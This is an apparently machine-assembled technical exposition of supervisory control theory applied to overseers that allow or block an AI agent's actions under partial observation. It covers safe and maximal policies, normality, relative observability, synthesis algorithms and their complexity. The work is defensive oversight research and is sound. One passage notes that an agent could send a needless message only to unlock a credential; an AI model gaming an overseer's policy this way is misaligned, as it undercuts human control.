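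The view does matter if the policy must also be nonblocking, meaning the agent can always finish. Suppose a customer either renews consent to data storage or lets it lapse. The agent can finish only by keeping the data if consent is renewed or deleting it if consent lapses, and the wrong action is forbidden. An overseer that sees the customer's decision can allow the right action each time, but one that doesn't has to block both actions, which is safe but leaves the agent unable to finish.

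A maximal policy exists whenever a safe one does, even though a union of observable behaviours is not always observable. This is because the union is still observable when the behaviours form a series, each containing the one before. If *w*, *w*′ and *we* are in the union, some behaviour in the series contains all three. That behaviour is observable, so if *w*′*e* can occur, it is in that behaviour and therefore in the union. Controllability carries over in the same way.

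One can build a maximal policy by starting with the behaviour of any safe policy and going through a list of all the legal sequences. If some safe policy allows both the current behaviour and the next sequence, that policy's behaviour becomes the current one. Otherwise, the current behaviour stays the same. The union of all these behaviours is controllable, observable and legal, so the theorem provides a safe policy that produces it. No safe policy can allow all of this behaviour and more, because any further legal sequence would have been added when the list reached it. The same argument works when the policies must also be nonblocking, because each behaviour contains the previous one and so keeps every way to finish. Because the list may be infinite, the argument proves only that a maximal policy exists.

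A most permissive policy exists exactly when there is only one maximal behaviour. By the argument just given, every safe policy is contained in some maximal one, so a single maximal behaviour contains them all. If there are two, a most permissive policy would have to contain both, which is impossible because no safe policy strictly extends either.

Under partial observation, a most permissive policy need not exist, but one can exist even when the overseer cannot enforce the legal set exactly. Su's slides are therefore too strong in stating that there is none. Take the version of Gu and Zhu's release system with a separate publishing step, and suppose that the overseer can no longer see when a freeze begins. Publishing is legal before a freeze and illegal during one, but the overseer's record is the same in both cases, so the legal set is not observable. The overseer cannot prevent a freeze,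 and one may have begun at any moment. Every safe policy must therefore block all publishing, and the policy that blocks nothing else is the most permissive one. In the read-and-send example, by contrast, the overseer has a choice because it can rule out the hidden event by withholding the credential.

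## When does a partial view still leave one most permissive policy?

The release system with hidden freezes has a most permissive policy because its overseer can't prevent the events it doesn't see. In the read-and-send example, the overseer can prevent such events, and there is no most permissive policy.

The most useful condition in the theory is that the overseer sees every event it can block. When this holds, a most permissive policy exists whenever a safe one does, as Yin and Lafortune note. The overseer doesn't need to see events it can't block. Tool calls usually satisfy the condition, since an overseer that decides whether to allow each call, like the one Gu and Zhu describe, also sees the call.

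### Why seeing every blockable event is enough

The proof relies on a property called normality, which dates from the same 1988 work as observability. A behaviour *M* is normal if the following holds for every history *w* in *M* and every history *w*′ in *L* with the same record:

- *w*′ is also in *M*.

A normal behaviour therefore contains either all the histories that could produce a given record or none of them. Observability applies only to look-alike histories that are both in *M*, whereas normality covers every history that could physically happen.

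Every normal behaviour is observable. Suppose *w* and *w*′ are look-alikes in a normal behaviour *M*, *we* is in *M*, and *w*′*e* is in *L*. Then *we* and *w*′*e* also leave the same record, so *w*′*e* is in *M* because *M* is normal.

The converse is false in general, but it holds for controllable behaviours when the overseer sees every event it can block. Let *M* be controllable and observable, and let *w*′ be any sequence in *L* with the same record as some *w* in *M*. We show by induction on the length of *w*′ that *w*′ is in *M*. The empty sequence is in *M* by definition. For a longer sequence, assume the claim for all shorter sequences and write *w*′ as *v*′*e*, where *e* is its last event.

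- If *e* is unobservable, *v*′ has the same record as *w*, so *v*′ is in *M* by assumption. The overseer can't block *e*, because it sees everything it can block. So *e* is uncontrollable, and *v*′*e* is in *M* because *M* is controllable.
- If *e* is observable, it is also the last visible event in *w*. Let *v* be the part of *w* before that event. Both *v* and *ve* are beginnings of *w*, so they are in *M*. Since *v* and *v*′ have the same record, *v*′ is in *M* by assumption. Then *v*′*e* is in *M* because *M* is observable.

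A union of normal behaviours is also normal. If *w* is in the union, it is in one of those behaviours, which contains every look-alike of *w*. Cao and Ying show in *Observability and Decentralized Control of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* that this remains true when events are possible only to a degree.

The union of the behaviours of all safe policies is legal, controllable and normal, and therefore observable, so some policy produces it. That policy allows everything that any safe policy allows. The argument also covers policies that must be nonblocking, because any way to finish under one of them is also in the union.

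Under the condition, observability and normality are equivalent for controllable behaviours, but not for all behaviours. For example, if a hidden, uncontrollable event can happen at the start, the behaviour that contains only the empty sequence is observable but not normal. Schmidt and *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) state the equivalence without mentioning controllability. This omission does no harm in practice, since every policy's behaviour is controllable.

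Intuitively, when the overseer sees everything it can block, its policy doesn't affect its uncertainty after a given record. Blocking can prevent a record from arising, but if the record does arise, every history that fits it is still possible. Blocking therefore never gives the overseer more information, so there is no trade-off between blocking now and allowing more later.

### Two ways to satisfy the condition

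In the read-and-send example, the overseer can block reads but can't see them. If the service starts logging reads, the condition holds, and one policy that allows all four legal sequences replaces the two maximal ones.

The condition also holds if the overseer loses its power over the credential, so that the agent can always read. The overseer can then block only sending, and it sees every message. There is again one most permissive policy, which is to block all messages. The overseer has gained nothing, since this policy is unique only because the send-first policy is no longer available.

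Su gives a weaker requirement, under which an observable behaviour is normal as long as the overseer sees every event that actually gets blocked. If each maximal policy blocks only visible events, all of them are normal and the union of any two is safe, so there can be only one maximal policy. Suppose the agent can also read public documentation, which leaves no log and doesn't affect what is legal. The overseer could block these reads, but no maximal policy would, so they don't affect uniqueness.

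### What normality gives up

When the condition fails, a designer can still look for the largest behaviour that is both controllable and normal. If any such behaviour exists, there is a unique largest one. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) still uses normality for this reason.

Schmidt gives a formula for the largest normal part of a legal set. It removes every sequence that has the same record as a forbidden one, along with all its continuations. If an uncontrollable event leads out of what remains, the set is trimmed as in the full-view procedure, and both steps are repeated until nothing changes.

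In the read-and-send example, the only forbidden sequence is *rs*, whose record is *s*. The legal sequences *s* and *sr* have the same record, so the formula removes them too, leaving the read-only policy.

A hidden event doesn't change the record, so it can never lead out of a normal behaviour. The overseer therefore has to act as if it could not block anything it can't see. Requiring normality gives a unique answer because the overseer in effect gives up control over the credential, as in the case where it had no such control. This rules out the send-first policy, which works by withholding the credential.

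Requiring normality can rule out every legal behaviour, even when a most permissive policy exists. Suppose an agent may do any amount of logged, harmless work but could also, at any moment, read a secret that it must never read. Reads are unlogged, but the overseer can prevent them by withholding the credential. Withholding it and allowing everything else permits every legal sequence, so this is the most permissive policy. Yet no legal behaviour is normal, not even doing nothing, because the agent could follow any legal history with a read and the record would look the same.

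Wonham and colleagues call this restriction to visible events the main shortcoming of normality. The result can be empty even when a safe policy exists.

### Relative observability

Cai and colleagues proposed relative observability in 2013 to fill the gap between normality and observability. The designer first fixes a reference set *C* of histories that contains every behaviour under consideration. A natural first choice is the legal set. A behaviour *M* inside *C* is relatively observable if the following holds for every *w* in *M*, every look-alike *w*′ in *C* and every event *e*:

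- If *we* is in *M* and *w*′*e* is in *L*, then *w*′*e* is in *M*.

The only change from observability is that *w*′ may come from anywhere in *C*, not just from *M*. (The published definition adds a similar condition on which histories count as finished. The small examples here concern only what the overseer blocks, so they leave it out.)

With this change, relative observability survives unions. Suppose *we* is in a union of relatively observable behaviours. Then it is in one of them, say *M*₁. Because *C* is fixed, the condition on *M*₁ already covers every look-alike in *C*, including those that only the other behaviours allow. So *w*′*e* is in *M*₁ and therefore in the union. Controllability also survives unions, so there is a unique largest behaviour with both properties.

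Every normal behaviour inside *C* is relatively observable, and every relatively observable behaviour is observable. Requiring relative observability therefore never yields a less permissive policy than requiring normality. If the overseer sees everything it can block, all three properties are equivalent for controllable behaviours, so the designer can use any of them without losing permissiveness.

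For the agent with the forbidden secret, relative observability gives the right policy, in which the overseer withholds the credential and allows everything else. The legal set contains no reads, so no two different histories in it have the same record, and the condition holds for the whole set.

A railway-like example from Cai and colleagues shows the same advantage in a less extreme form. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never share a section. Suppose the first vehicle is in the third section. The second could safely enter the first section if a stoplight then held it there, but once it passes the light, nothing can stop it from continuing into the third. The overseer controls the light but doesn't see vehicles pass it. Relative observability allows the second vehicle to enter and wait at the light, but under normality the overseer may not rely on the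 light, so the second vehicle must stay at the station until the first reaches the end of the track.

In the read-and-send example, however, relative observability does no better than normality. The send-first policy allows a message when the record is empty. But the record is also empty after the agent has read the secret, and the legal set contains this history, after which a message is forbidden. The send-first policy therefore fails the test, even though it would never let this history happen. The unique answer is again the read-only policy, even when the task requires the send-first one.

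The answer need not even be maximal. Recall the agent that approves a complaint and may then refund the customer's card or give store credit, but not both, where the overseer sees the approval and neither payment. The three approaches give different results:

- Normality blocks the approval itself, because an approval followed by both payments leaves the same record as an approval alone.
- Relative observability allows the approval but blocks both payments. A refund after store credit would be forbidden, and the overseer can't tell whether the customer has already received the credit. The same goes for store credit after a refund.
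- Each maximal policy allows the approval and one of the two payments.

If the task is finished only when the customer has been paid, relative observability leaves no usable policy, although either maximal policy would do.

The designer can avoid these results by choosing a smaller reference set. The refund becomes acceptable if *C* leaves out store credit, and so does the send-first policy if *C* is the send-first behaviour. In the smallest case, where *C* is *M* itself, relative observability is the same as observability. The answer is therefore unique only for a fixed *C*, and a designer who shrinks *C* to get a better answer is already choosing among the maximal policies.

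### A test with five vehicles

Cai and colleagues compared the two properties on a model of a factory cell in which five automated vehicles carry parts between two input stations, three workstations and an output station. The vehicles must not share certain zones or the loading area, and the workstations have limited capacity. The overseer can block ten events, two per vehicle. With a full view, the most permissive policy has 4,406 states. They then hid different sets of blockable events and computed the largest behaviour they could under each property.

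| Hidden events | States, relative observability | States, normality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4,406 | 4,406 |
| 13 | 4,406 | 3,516 |
| 21 | 4,348 | 0 |
| 31, 43 | 4,215 | 1,485 |
| 41, 51 | 3,854 | 0 |
| 11, 31, 41 | 163 | 0 |
| 13, 23, 31, 33, 41, 43, 51, 53 | 579 | 0 |

Hiding event 13 doesn't reduce permissiveness under relative observability, because the full-view policy never has to tell apart histories that differ only in that event. That policy remains enforceable and therefore the most permissive, even though the overseer can't see everything it can block. The condition at the start of this section is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Requiring normality in the same case unnecessarily loses 890 states.

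When event 21 is hidden, requiring normality leaves no policy, while requiring relative observability leaves one that keeps almost 99% of the states. In the last row, the overseer sees only two of the ten events it can block and still has a policy with 579 states.

State counts are only a proxy for permissiveness. A state is a distinct situation that the policy must track, and a stricter policy sometimes needs more of them. A policy that lets an agent rerun a test forever needs one state for the reruns, while a policy that allows at most ten reruns needs eleven. A vital delivery and a pointless detour also count equally in these totals. A count of zero is unambiguous, though, because it means no policy with the required property lets the vehicles finish.

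Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages*, repeated the test with a second method and more sets of hidden events. They report that the two methods agree, but two of the shared rows differ slightly. The second method gives 3,795 states instead of 3,854 with events 41 and 51 hidden, and 563 instead of 579 in the last row. This is probably because the 2013 method shrinks the reference set from one round to the next, which loosens the test. The 2013 method needed more than one round only in these two rows.

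### Choosing what to log

The same computation can tell a designer which missing log would help most. Hide an event, compute the largest relatively observable behaviour, and see how much is lost. (In the worst case the cost grows exponentially, but these runs were feasible.)

Cai and colleagues use the last two rows of the table this way. Events 31 and 41 are hidden in both rows. Also hiding event 11, in which the first vehicle enters zone 1, leaves 163 states, whereas hiding six other events instead leaves 579. Event 11 therefore seems to matter more than the other six together. Event 11 is not hidden alone in any row, so this comparison measures its value only when events 31 and 41 are also hidden.

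That qualification matters because the losses from hiding different events don't always add up. In the 2016 results, they do for events 31 and 43: hiding the first loses 104 states, hiding the second loses 87, and hiding both loses 191. But hiding event 51 alone loses only 6 states, while hiding it with event 41 loses 611. Hiding event 41 with event 24 loses 284. A designer who tested events one at a time could conclude that event 51 is hardly worth logging, which is wrong if event 41 is also hidden.

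Events that the overseer can't block may be the most valuable ones to log. In the vehicle model, these events have even numbers. Hiding event 31 leaves 4,302 states, and hiding the unblockable event 12 as well leaves 1,736. Hiding 12, 33 and 51 leaves only 94, while hiding eight blockable events, including 33 and 51, leaves 563. The condition for uniqueness doesn't require the overseer to see unblockable events. An overseer that sees all ten blockable events but misses event 12 is therefore sure to have a most permissive policy, but it may be a poor one.

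The position of logs can matter more than their number. Su models two cars that pass one after another through a warehouse with four tracks and must not meet on the first three. With sensors at the entrances to tracks 1 and 4, the largest normal behaviour has 16 states, and the overseer needs only one traffic light, at track 1. If the designer moves the second sensor from track 4 to track 3, the largest normal behaviour is empty. The overseer then sees a car enter track 3 but never learns that it has left, so no policy can safely let the other car in. An overseer that has to keep two agents from editing the same file at the same time similarly needs a record of when the first agent finishes, not just of when it starts.

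An extra log never rules out a policy, because the overseer can ignore it, but it can mean that there is no longer a single most permissive policy. Suppose that in the refund example a payment without an approved complaint is forbidden, and that the overseer sees neither approvals nor payments. It must then block refunds and store credit at all times, and the most permissive policy blocks nothing else. If the company starts to log approvals, the overseer can allow either a refund or store credit after each approval, but not both. There are now two maximal policies and no most permissive one, although each allows everything the old policy did plus one type of payment after an approval.

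## How can a maximal policy be found, and how should one choose among several?

An overseer that sees everything can look up the current state in a table. With a partial view, it often doesn't know the current state, but it can keep a list of every state the system might be in. Control theorists call this list the state estimate, and the main methods for finding a maximal policy start from it.

### Keeping a state estimate

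The read-and-send example has five states, one for each possible sequence: *start*, *read*, *sent*, *sent then read*, and the forbidden *read then sent*. At first, the estimate contains only *start*. If the overseer grants the credential, it has to add *read*, because the agent may now read without the overseer seeing it. If it withholds the credential, the estimate does not change. When the overseer sees a message, it replaces each state in the estimate with the one the message leads to, and drops any state in which no message was possible.

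The estimate therefore depends on the overseer's own decisions as well as on the record. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) notes that knowing the policy makes the estimate more precise, because blocking rules out some sequences. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) calls the result a "controlled state estimate".

### A graph that contains every safe policy

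Yin and Lafortune arrange the estimates in a graph they call the All Inclusive Controller, in which the overseer and the system take turns, as in a game. At a decision node, the overseer has just made an observation and chooses which events to allow. That choice leads to an observation node, where the estimate also includes every state the system can reach through allowed hidden events. Each visible event that can happen next leads to a new decision node.

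The graph leaves out unsafe decisions. To find them, Yin and Lafortune first mark the unsafe states, which are the forbidden states and any state from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to a forbidden one. A decision stays in the graph if the system can't reach an unsafe state through allowed hidden events followed by at most one allowed visible event. The check can stop there because the overseer decides again after the visible event, and from a safe state it can always avoid the forbidden states by blocking every controllable event.

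For the read-and-send example, the check gives these results:

| Estimate before the decision | Allowed | Estimate until the next observation | Estimate after a message | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | nothing | *start* | – | yes |
| *start* | *r* | *start*, *read* | – | yes |
| *start* | *s* | *start* | *sent* | yes |
| *start* | *r* and *s* | *start*, *read* | *sent*, *read then sent* | no |
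| *sent* | nothing | *sent* | – | yes |
| *sent* | *r* | *sent*, *sent then read* | – | yes |

Only one of the four opening decisions, allowing both *r* and *s*, must be removed. The remaining decisions can be combined in four ways, which give the same four safe behaviours as the list of eight policies.

A policy is safe exactly when all its decisions are in the graph. The system could be in any state in the estimate, so a safe policy's estimate never contains an unsafe state. Conversely, if all of a policy's decisions are in the graph, its estimate contains only safe states, and the true state is always among them. The graph is finite, but it can contain infinitely many policies, because a policy may decide differently each time it returns to the same estimate.

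### Building a policy one decision at a time

The simplest way to extract a maximal policy is to choose greedily. At each decision node, the overseer picks a decision that no other available decision strictly extends, ignoring permissions for events that couldn't occur.

The greedy policy is maximal. If some safe policy allowed everything the greedy one allows and more, there would be a first record after which it allowed something extra. The two policies would have allowed the same things until then, so they would have the same estimate. The larger policy's decision would therefore also be available in the graph and would extend the greedy choice. This is impossible, because the overseer chose a decision that no other available decision extends.

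In the read-and-send example, a greedy overseer can start by allowing *r*, which gives the read-only policy. It can also start by allowing *s* and then grant the credential after a message, which gives the send-first policy.

The whole graph can be exponentially larger than the system, so Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues don't build it. Their overseer works online, which means that it computes each decision during the run, right after the observation before it. The designer supplies a priority order over the controllable events. After each observation, the overseer does the following:

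1. Update the estimate, and start with a decision that allows only the uncontrollable events.
2. Take the highest-priority event on the list that could occur under the decision so far.
3. Allow the event if unsafe states remain out of reach, and otherwise block it. Either way, remove it from the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no event left on the list could occur.

If *r* has priority over *s*, this procedure gives the read-only policy, and if *s* has priority, it gives the send-first policy.

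Step 2 passes over events that can't occur yet, because otherwise the result might not be maximal. Suppose an agent can mount a backup drive and then wipe it, the overseer sees neither event, and wiping is forbidden. If wiping came first on the list and the overseer didn't pass over it, the overseer would allow wiping, since it can't happen while no drive is mounted. It would then have to block mounting, and the agent could do nothing. By passing over wiping at first, the overseer allows mounting and then blocks wiping.

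If a most permissive policy exists, it is the only maximal policy, so every priority order produces it. If two orders produce different behaviours, then no most permissive policy exists. Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues also prove that putting all the hidden events first gives a policy that allows at least the largest controllable and normal behaviour. In the read-and-send example, that order produces the read-only policy.

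For very large systems, the overseer can limit its search to a fixed number of steps ahead and treat everything beyond as forbidden. The resulting policy is safe but may not be maximal. Searching further ahead never makes the policy less permissive when the overseer has a full view, but it can when the view is partial. In one example, a five-step search forbids a sequence that a four-step search allows.

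### Where greedy choices disappoint

Suppose the read-and-send agent can send a message only after a manager has opened an outside channel. The overseer can see the channel being opened but can't block it. At the start, reading is the only blockable event that can occur, and allowing it is safe, so a greedy overseer grants the credential whatever its priorities. Once the channel opens, the agent may already have read the secret, so the overseer has to block messages permanently.

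The send-first policy is still safe and maximal here, but it withholds the credential at a moment when granting it would be safe, which no greedy policy does. Allowing less at the start would have allowed more later, and the greedy result is useless to a company whose agent has to send messages. Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues found examples of this kind, which refuted a claim in their own earlier work. The example also shows that agreement between priority orders doesn't prove there is only one maximal policy, since every order gives the read-only policy even though there are two maximal policies.

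Greedy choices can also lead to a dead end. In another of their examples, two users each need resources A and B at the same time, and the rules forbid one user from holding A while the other holds B. The overseer sees requests and returns, but not who has taken what. The greedy policy lets either user take A early. Because either may then be holding A, the policy later has to refuse B to both, so neither can finish.

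They then hid the requests as well, and the method avoided this dead end in the run they describe. With requests hidden, one decision has to cover everything the users might do before the next return. The conflict therefore appears in the first decision, and the priority order resolves it by giving one user both resources.

### Policies that must leave a way to finish

To avoid such dead ends, the policy must be nonblocking as well as safe. Yin and Lafortune's *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2015) gave the first algorithm that finds a safe, nonblocking and maximal policy whenever one exists. According to Goorden and Reniers's *Supervisor synthesis under partial observation of uncontrollable events using full observation synthesis*, the algorithm builds the All Inclusive Controller, reduces it to a graph of the policies that are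 also nonblocking, and picks decisions from that graph. If the chosen decisions could trap the agent in a loop, the algorithm unfolds the loop into separate nodes so that the policy can decide differently on a later visit.

An overseer sometimes needs to remember what it allowed the last time it had the same estimate of the situation. Suppose an agent has to compensate a customer by card or with store credit, but never both. For some customers only one of the two works, and the overseer sees neither the payments nor which one works. It does see a daily reminder, which arrives only while the customer is still unpaid. After each reminder its estimate is the same, so without memory it would have to make the same decision every day. If it always allows only card payments, the agent can never pay a customer whose card doesn't work, and allowing only store credit has the same problem. If it alternates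 between the two, the agent always has a way to pay the customer and can never make both payments.

Goorden and Reniers offer a simpler method when the overseer sees every event it can block. They treat each estimate as a single state and apply the full-view procedure. An estimate containing both a finished state and a dead end would then count as finished, so they also record which events lead from each state towards a finish. They remove an estimate as soon as one of its unfinished states has lost all of those events.

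### Testing a policy and enlarging it

A developer often already has a safe policy and wants to know whether it is stricter than necessary. Yin and Lafortune test this by checking every larger decision the graph offers at each estimate the policy can reach. The policy is maximal exactly when each of these larger decisions would force the overseer to later forbid something the policy currently allows.

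The algorithm for computing this starts with every pair of a node from the existing policy and a node from the graph. It discards the pairs in which the graph cannot match what the policy allows, and repeats this until no more can be discarded. A larger decision is acceptable if the pair it leads to remains.

A policy that allows a message at the start but never grants the credential is not maximal. Its decision at the start can't be enlarged, because the only larger decision, allowing both *r* and *s*, isn't in the graph. But after a message, the overseer could grant the credential without giving up anything. This change gives the send-first policy.

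In the version with the outside channel, the send-first policy passes the test even though no greedy method finds it. The graph contains a larger opening decision, which is to grant the credential, but an overseer that granted it would have to block messages once the channel opened.

A single enlargement may not be enough to reach a maximal policy, and Yin and Lafortune left open whether repeated enlargement always ends. It might not end because a more permissive policy may need more memory. In their example, two visible events lead to different estimates under the old policy, but the larger decision makes these estimates the same, so the overseer has to remember which event occurred.

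### Starting from what the task requires

A designer can also state in advance the minimum behaviour that the agent must be allowed. Yin and Lafortune's *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* shows how to find a maximal policy that keeps the agent within the legal set and allows all of this minimum behaviour, provided that at least one safe policy allows it.

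The method first finds the smallest behaviour that contains the minimum and that some policy can produce. If this behaviour includes a forbidden sequence, no safe policy can meet the requirements. For example, suppose a designer requires that the original read-and-send agent be able to begin with either a read or a message. No safe policy allows both, so the designer has to drop one requirement.

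If the smallest behaviour is legal, the overseer can proceed almost greedily. At each estimate, it picks a largest decision among those that keep the required behaviour possible. In the version with the outside channel, a designer might require that the agent can send a message once the channel is open. Granting the credential at the start would make this impossible, so the overseer withholds it, allows the message, and then grants the credential. This is the send-first policy.

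This version of the method doesn't ensure that the agent can finish. *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Nonblocking Supervisors for the Lower Bound Containment Problem* adds that condition. The project summary *Development of Novel Architectures for Control and Diagnosis* describes DPO-SYNT, a software tool that implements these constructions.

A required minimum suits tasks that must never fail. It may still leave several maximal policies, and it doesn't help when two desirable behaviours conflict and neither is necessary.

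### Weighing the tasks

Inclusion can't rank the read-only and send-first policies, so choosing between them requires some other measure. One option is to count how many of the agent's tasks each policy lets it complete. Suppose that 60% of tasks need only a read, 30% need only a message, and 10% need a message and then a read:

| Policy | Read only (60%) | Send only (30%) | Send, then read (10%) | Tasks completed |
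|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | yes | no | no | 60% |
| Send-first | no | yes | yes | 40% |

By this count, the read-only policy is better, and stays better as long as more than half of the tasks need only a read. But if a task that needs both steps is worth four times as much as any other, the send-first policy scores 30 + 4 × 10 = 70, against 60 for the read-only policy.

The table is accurate only if an agent with a read-only task doesn't send a needless message just to obtain the credential. The send-first policy would allow such a message, and an agent that sent one could complete every task. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless message to an outsider does, which the rules don't cover.

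Enlarging a policy never makes a task impossible, so with any weights of this kind, at least one of the best policies is maximal. (This may not hold if refusals are penalized.) The weights also can't affect safety, because every candidate is safe. Gu and Zhu make the same point about their method, which chooses among safe policies using estimates of what the agent will propose. If the estimates are wrong, the agent meets more obstacles than necessary, but the policy remains safe.

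Even when many secrets produce many maximal policies, the designer may not need to compare them all. If each task concerns only one secret and its recipient, the designer can choose for each pair separately, so twenty secrets need only twenty comparisons. If tasks involve several secrets, the choices depend on each other and can't be made separately. The designer could then search the All Inclusive Controller, which Yin and Lafortune suggest using to find the best policy for a given cost function. Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues suggest simulating different priority orders, which takes less computation but can only find policies that the online method can reach.

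### Randomising between safe policies

An overseer could also toss a coin at the start of each run and follow the read-only policy on heads and the send-first policy on tails. Each run would then follow one safe policy, so no forbidden sequence could occur. But the overseer must keep to the result until the run ends. If it tossed again while the record was still empty, it might grant the credential after the first toss and allow a message after the second.

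With the shares in the table, choosing by coin flip lets the agent complete 50% of tasks on average, less than under the read-only policy. A random mixture can never beat the better of the two policies on this measure, but it gives each type of task an even chance of being allowed, whereas either fixed policy always excludes some. That is useful if the designer doesn't know the shares or thinks it unfair to always refuse some users.

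Randomising also exposes a weakness in defining permissiveness by inclusion, which records only whether a sequence can ever happen. Over many runs, the coin-tossing overseer allows *r*, *s* and *sr* but never *rs*, which is exactly the legal set and which no fixed policy can produce. *Control using nondeterministic supervisors for partially observed discrete event systems* (Kumar, Jiang and colleagues, 2004) shows that such overseers need to satisfy only a weaker form of observability. An overseer that chose at random among all safe policies would even be the most permissive one, because every sequence that some safe policy allows could occur in some run. But a user whose task fails in one run gains little from the fact that a different random choice could have allowed it.

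### Who sets the weights

Under the theory, the designer chooses the weights. In the example with two users, Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues give one user priority until that user has returned both resources, then give the other priority "for the sake of fairness". Neither user could be trusted to set that order alone, since each would benefit from always going first.

The overseer's developer usually knows the safety rules but not the mix of tasks the agent will be given. The company that deploys the agent knows more about that mix and about the consequences of a failed task, so it is better placed to set a default policy. The person who assigns a task knows what it needs and could choose the policy for that run. Since both policies are safe, a mistaken or even malicious choice can block useful work but can't cause a leak, as long as nobody can change the choice during the run.

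Sometimes a small change to the system makes the choice unnecessary. Suppose the agent has to request the credential, the request appears in the record, and the service then issues the credential automatically. The overseer can now see and block both requests and messages, so a most permissive policy exists. It allows every request, and allows a message only if no request has come before it. The agent can complete all three types of task in the table, and loses only the option of sending a message after requesting the credential but not using it.

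## How much computation does the guarantee take?

The read-and-send example has five states and the largest version of the release system has 32, so a patient reader can work out their policies by hand. Larger systems need a computer, and for some of them no computer is fast enough. The amount of work depends on which of four tasks the designer has in mind:

- checking whether some policy produces a given behaviour exactly
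- deciding whether any policy meets a set of requirements
- computing a policy before the agent runs
- deciding, during the run, what to allow next

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by the time and memory they take in the worst case:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.
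- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

NP includes all of P, and PSPACE includes all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that each larger class contains problems the smaller one does not. A problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in that class, and it is complete if it also belongs to the class.

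### One diagram and one overseer

The table below compares the four tasks when a single diagram with *n* states describes the system and its rules. The second task has three rows because the amount of computation it takes depends on the requirements.

| Task | Full view | Partial view |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether some policy produces a given behaviour exactly | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decide whether a safe policy exists | polynomial | polynomial |
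| Decide whether a safe policy exists that allows a required minimum | polynomial | not polynomial unless P = NP |
| Decide whether a policy exists under which the agent never gets stuck | polynomial | PSPACE-hard |
| Write out a policy before the run | polynomial | exponential in the worst case |
| Decide the next step of a safe policy | look up a table | polynomial |

Most of these results come from *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987). When the overseer has a full view, the procedure that removes states is fast, because each round only searches the diagram and removes at least one state, so there are at most *n* rounds.

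Tsitsiklis shows that, even when the agent is fully visible, it is NP-complete to decide whether an overseer with at most a given number of states can do the same job as a given policy. To shrink an overseer, the designer merges states that the overseer never needs to tell apart. This is like colouring the points of a network with few colours so that linked points always differ, a well-known NP-complete problem. A larger overseer works just as well, so a designer who can't find the smallest one only uses some extra storage.

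It is still easy to check whether an exact behaviour is enforceable when the overseer has only a partial view. The algorithm searches for two histories that violate observability, extending them side by side so that their visible events stay the same. It only has to store the states they have reached, which form at most about *n*³ combinations.

A designer may know that a policy exists but still be unable to write it down. In an example from Tsitsiklis, a hidden event first picks one of *n* yes-or-no checks and fixes its result. The overseer then sees all *n* results, learns which check was picked, and must allow only the final step that matches that check's result. Until it learns which check matters, it has to remember every result, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states. For 30 checks that is more than a billion states, although about 2,000 are enough to describe the system itself.

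The computation in the general problem also comes from the number of possible state estimates. An estimate can be any non-empty set of states, so *n* states give up to 2ⁿ − 1 estimates. The limit is 31 for the read-and-send example, where only four arise under safe policies, and more than four billion for a system with 32 states.

These numbers matter much less if the overseer works online, computing its policy during the run. It stores only its current estimate, which takes one bit per state, and in the example with 30 checks it can store the 30 results. The priority method of Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues takes polynomial time per step, because it tests each blockable event once by searching through at most *n* states. A safe and maximal policy is therefore practical to compute online, even with a partial view.

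The problem becomes hard when the agent must be able to do certain things as well as stay safe. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then always tell whether a suitable policy exists. Yin and Lafortune's method for guaranteeing a required minimum of behavior therefore can't be fast on every system.

Deciding whether the overseer can keep the agent from getting stuck is PSPACE-hard. In Tsitsiklis's proof, a hidden event picks one condition from a list. The overseer and the environment then take turns setting switches, and the agent ends up stuck if the picked condition is false. Since the overseer doesn't know which condition was picked, it needs a strategy that makes all of them true, whatever the environment does. Deciding whether a player has such a strategy is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The same proof also works for the nonblocking condition if every ending in which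 the agent isn't stuck counts as finished.

### Systems with many parts

The number *n* can itself be enormous. Suppose the release agent handles several releases at once, each with its own sixteen stages, which share the freeze but are otherwise independent. Every combination of stages, with or without a freeze, is then a separate state:

| Releases | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 512 |
| 5 | 2,097,152 |
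| 10 | about 2.2 trillion |

Each further release adds one small diagram to the system's description but multiplies the number of states by sixteen. This growth is called state explosion.

Data can make the explosion worse. Gu and Zhu let a mark in their net carry details, such as which version of the software a reviewer approved. Before computing a policy, they replace each place with one place per possible value, and each step with one step per combination of values. A step that involves three details with ten possible values each can turn into 1,000 steps. The expanded net can be exponentially larger than the original, and its number of states can be exponential in the size of the expanded net.

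Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, show that an algorithm is unlikely to avoid the explosion in general by working with the parts directly. Deciding whether some policy produces exactly the desired behaviour is PSPACE-complete, even if the overseer sees everything and a single small diagram describes that behaviour. Their proof uses a system in which the overseer can't block anything, so the only question is whether the parts together behave as the diagram describes. The difficulty therefore comes from predicting what the parts can do together, before anyone chooses what to block.

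An overseer that works online still faces this difficulty. Rohloff and Lafortune show that deciding whether a single event is safe to allow at the start is also PSPACE-complete. In their proof, the overseer can block the first event but nothing after it, so before allowing that event it has to predict everything the system might do afterwards. The rollout that completes by itself is a small example of the same problem.

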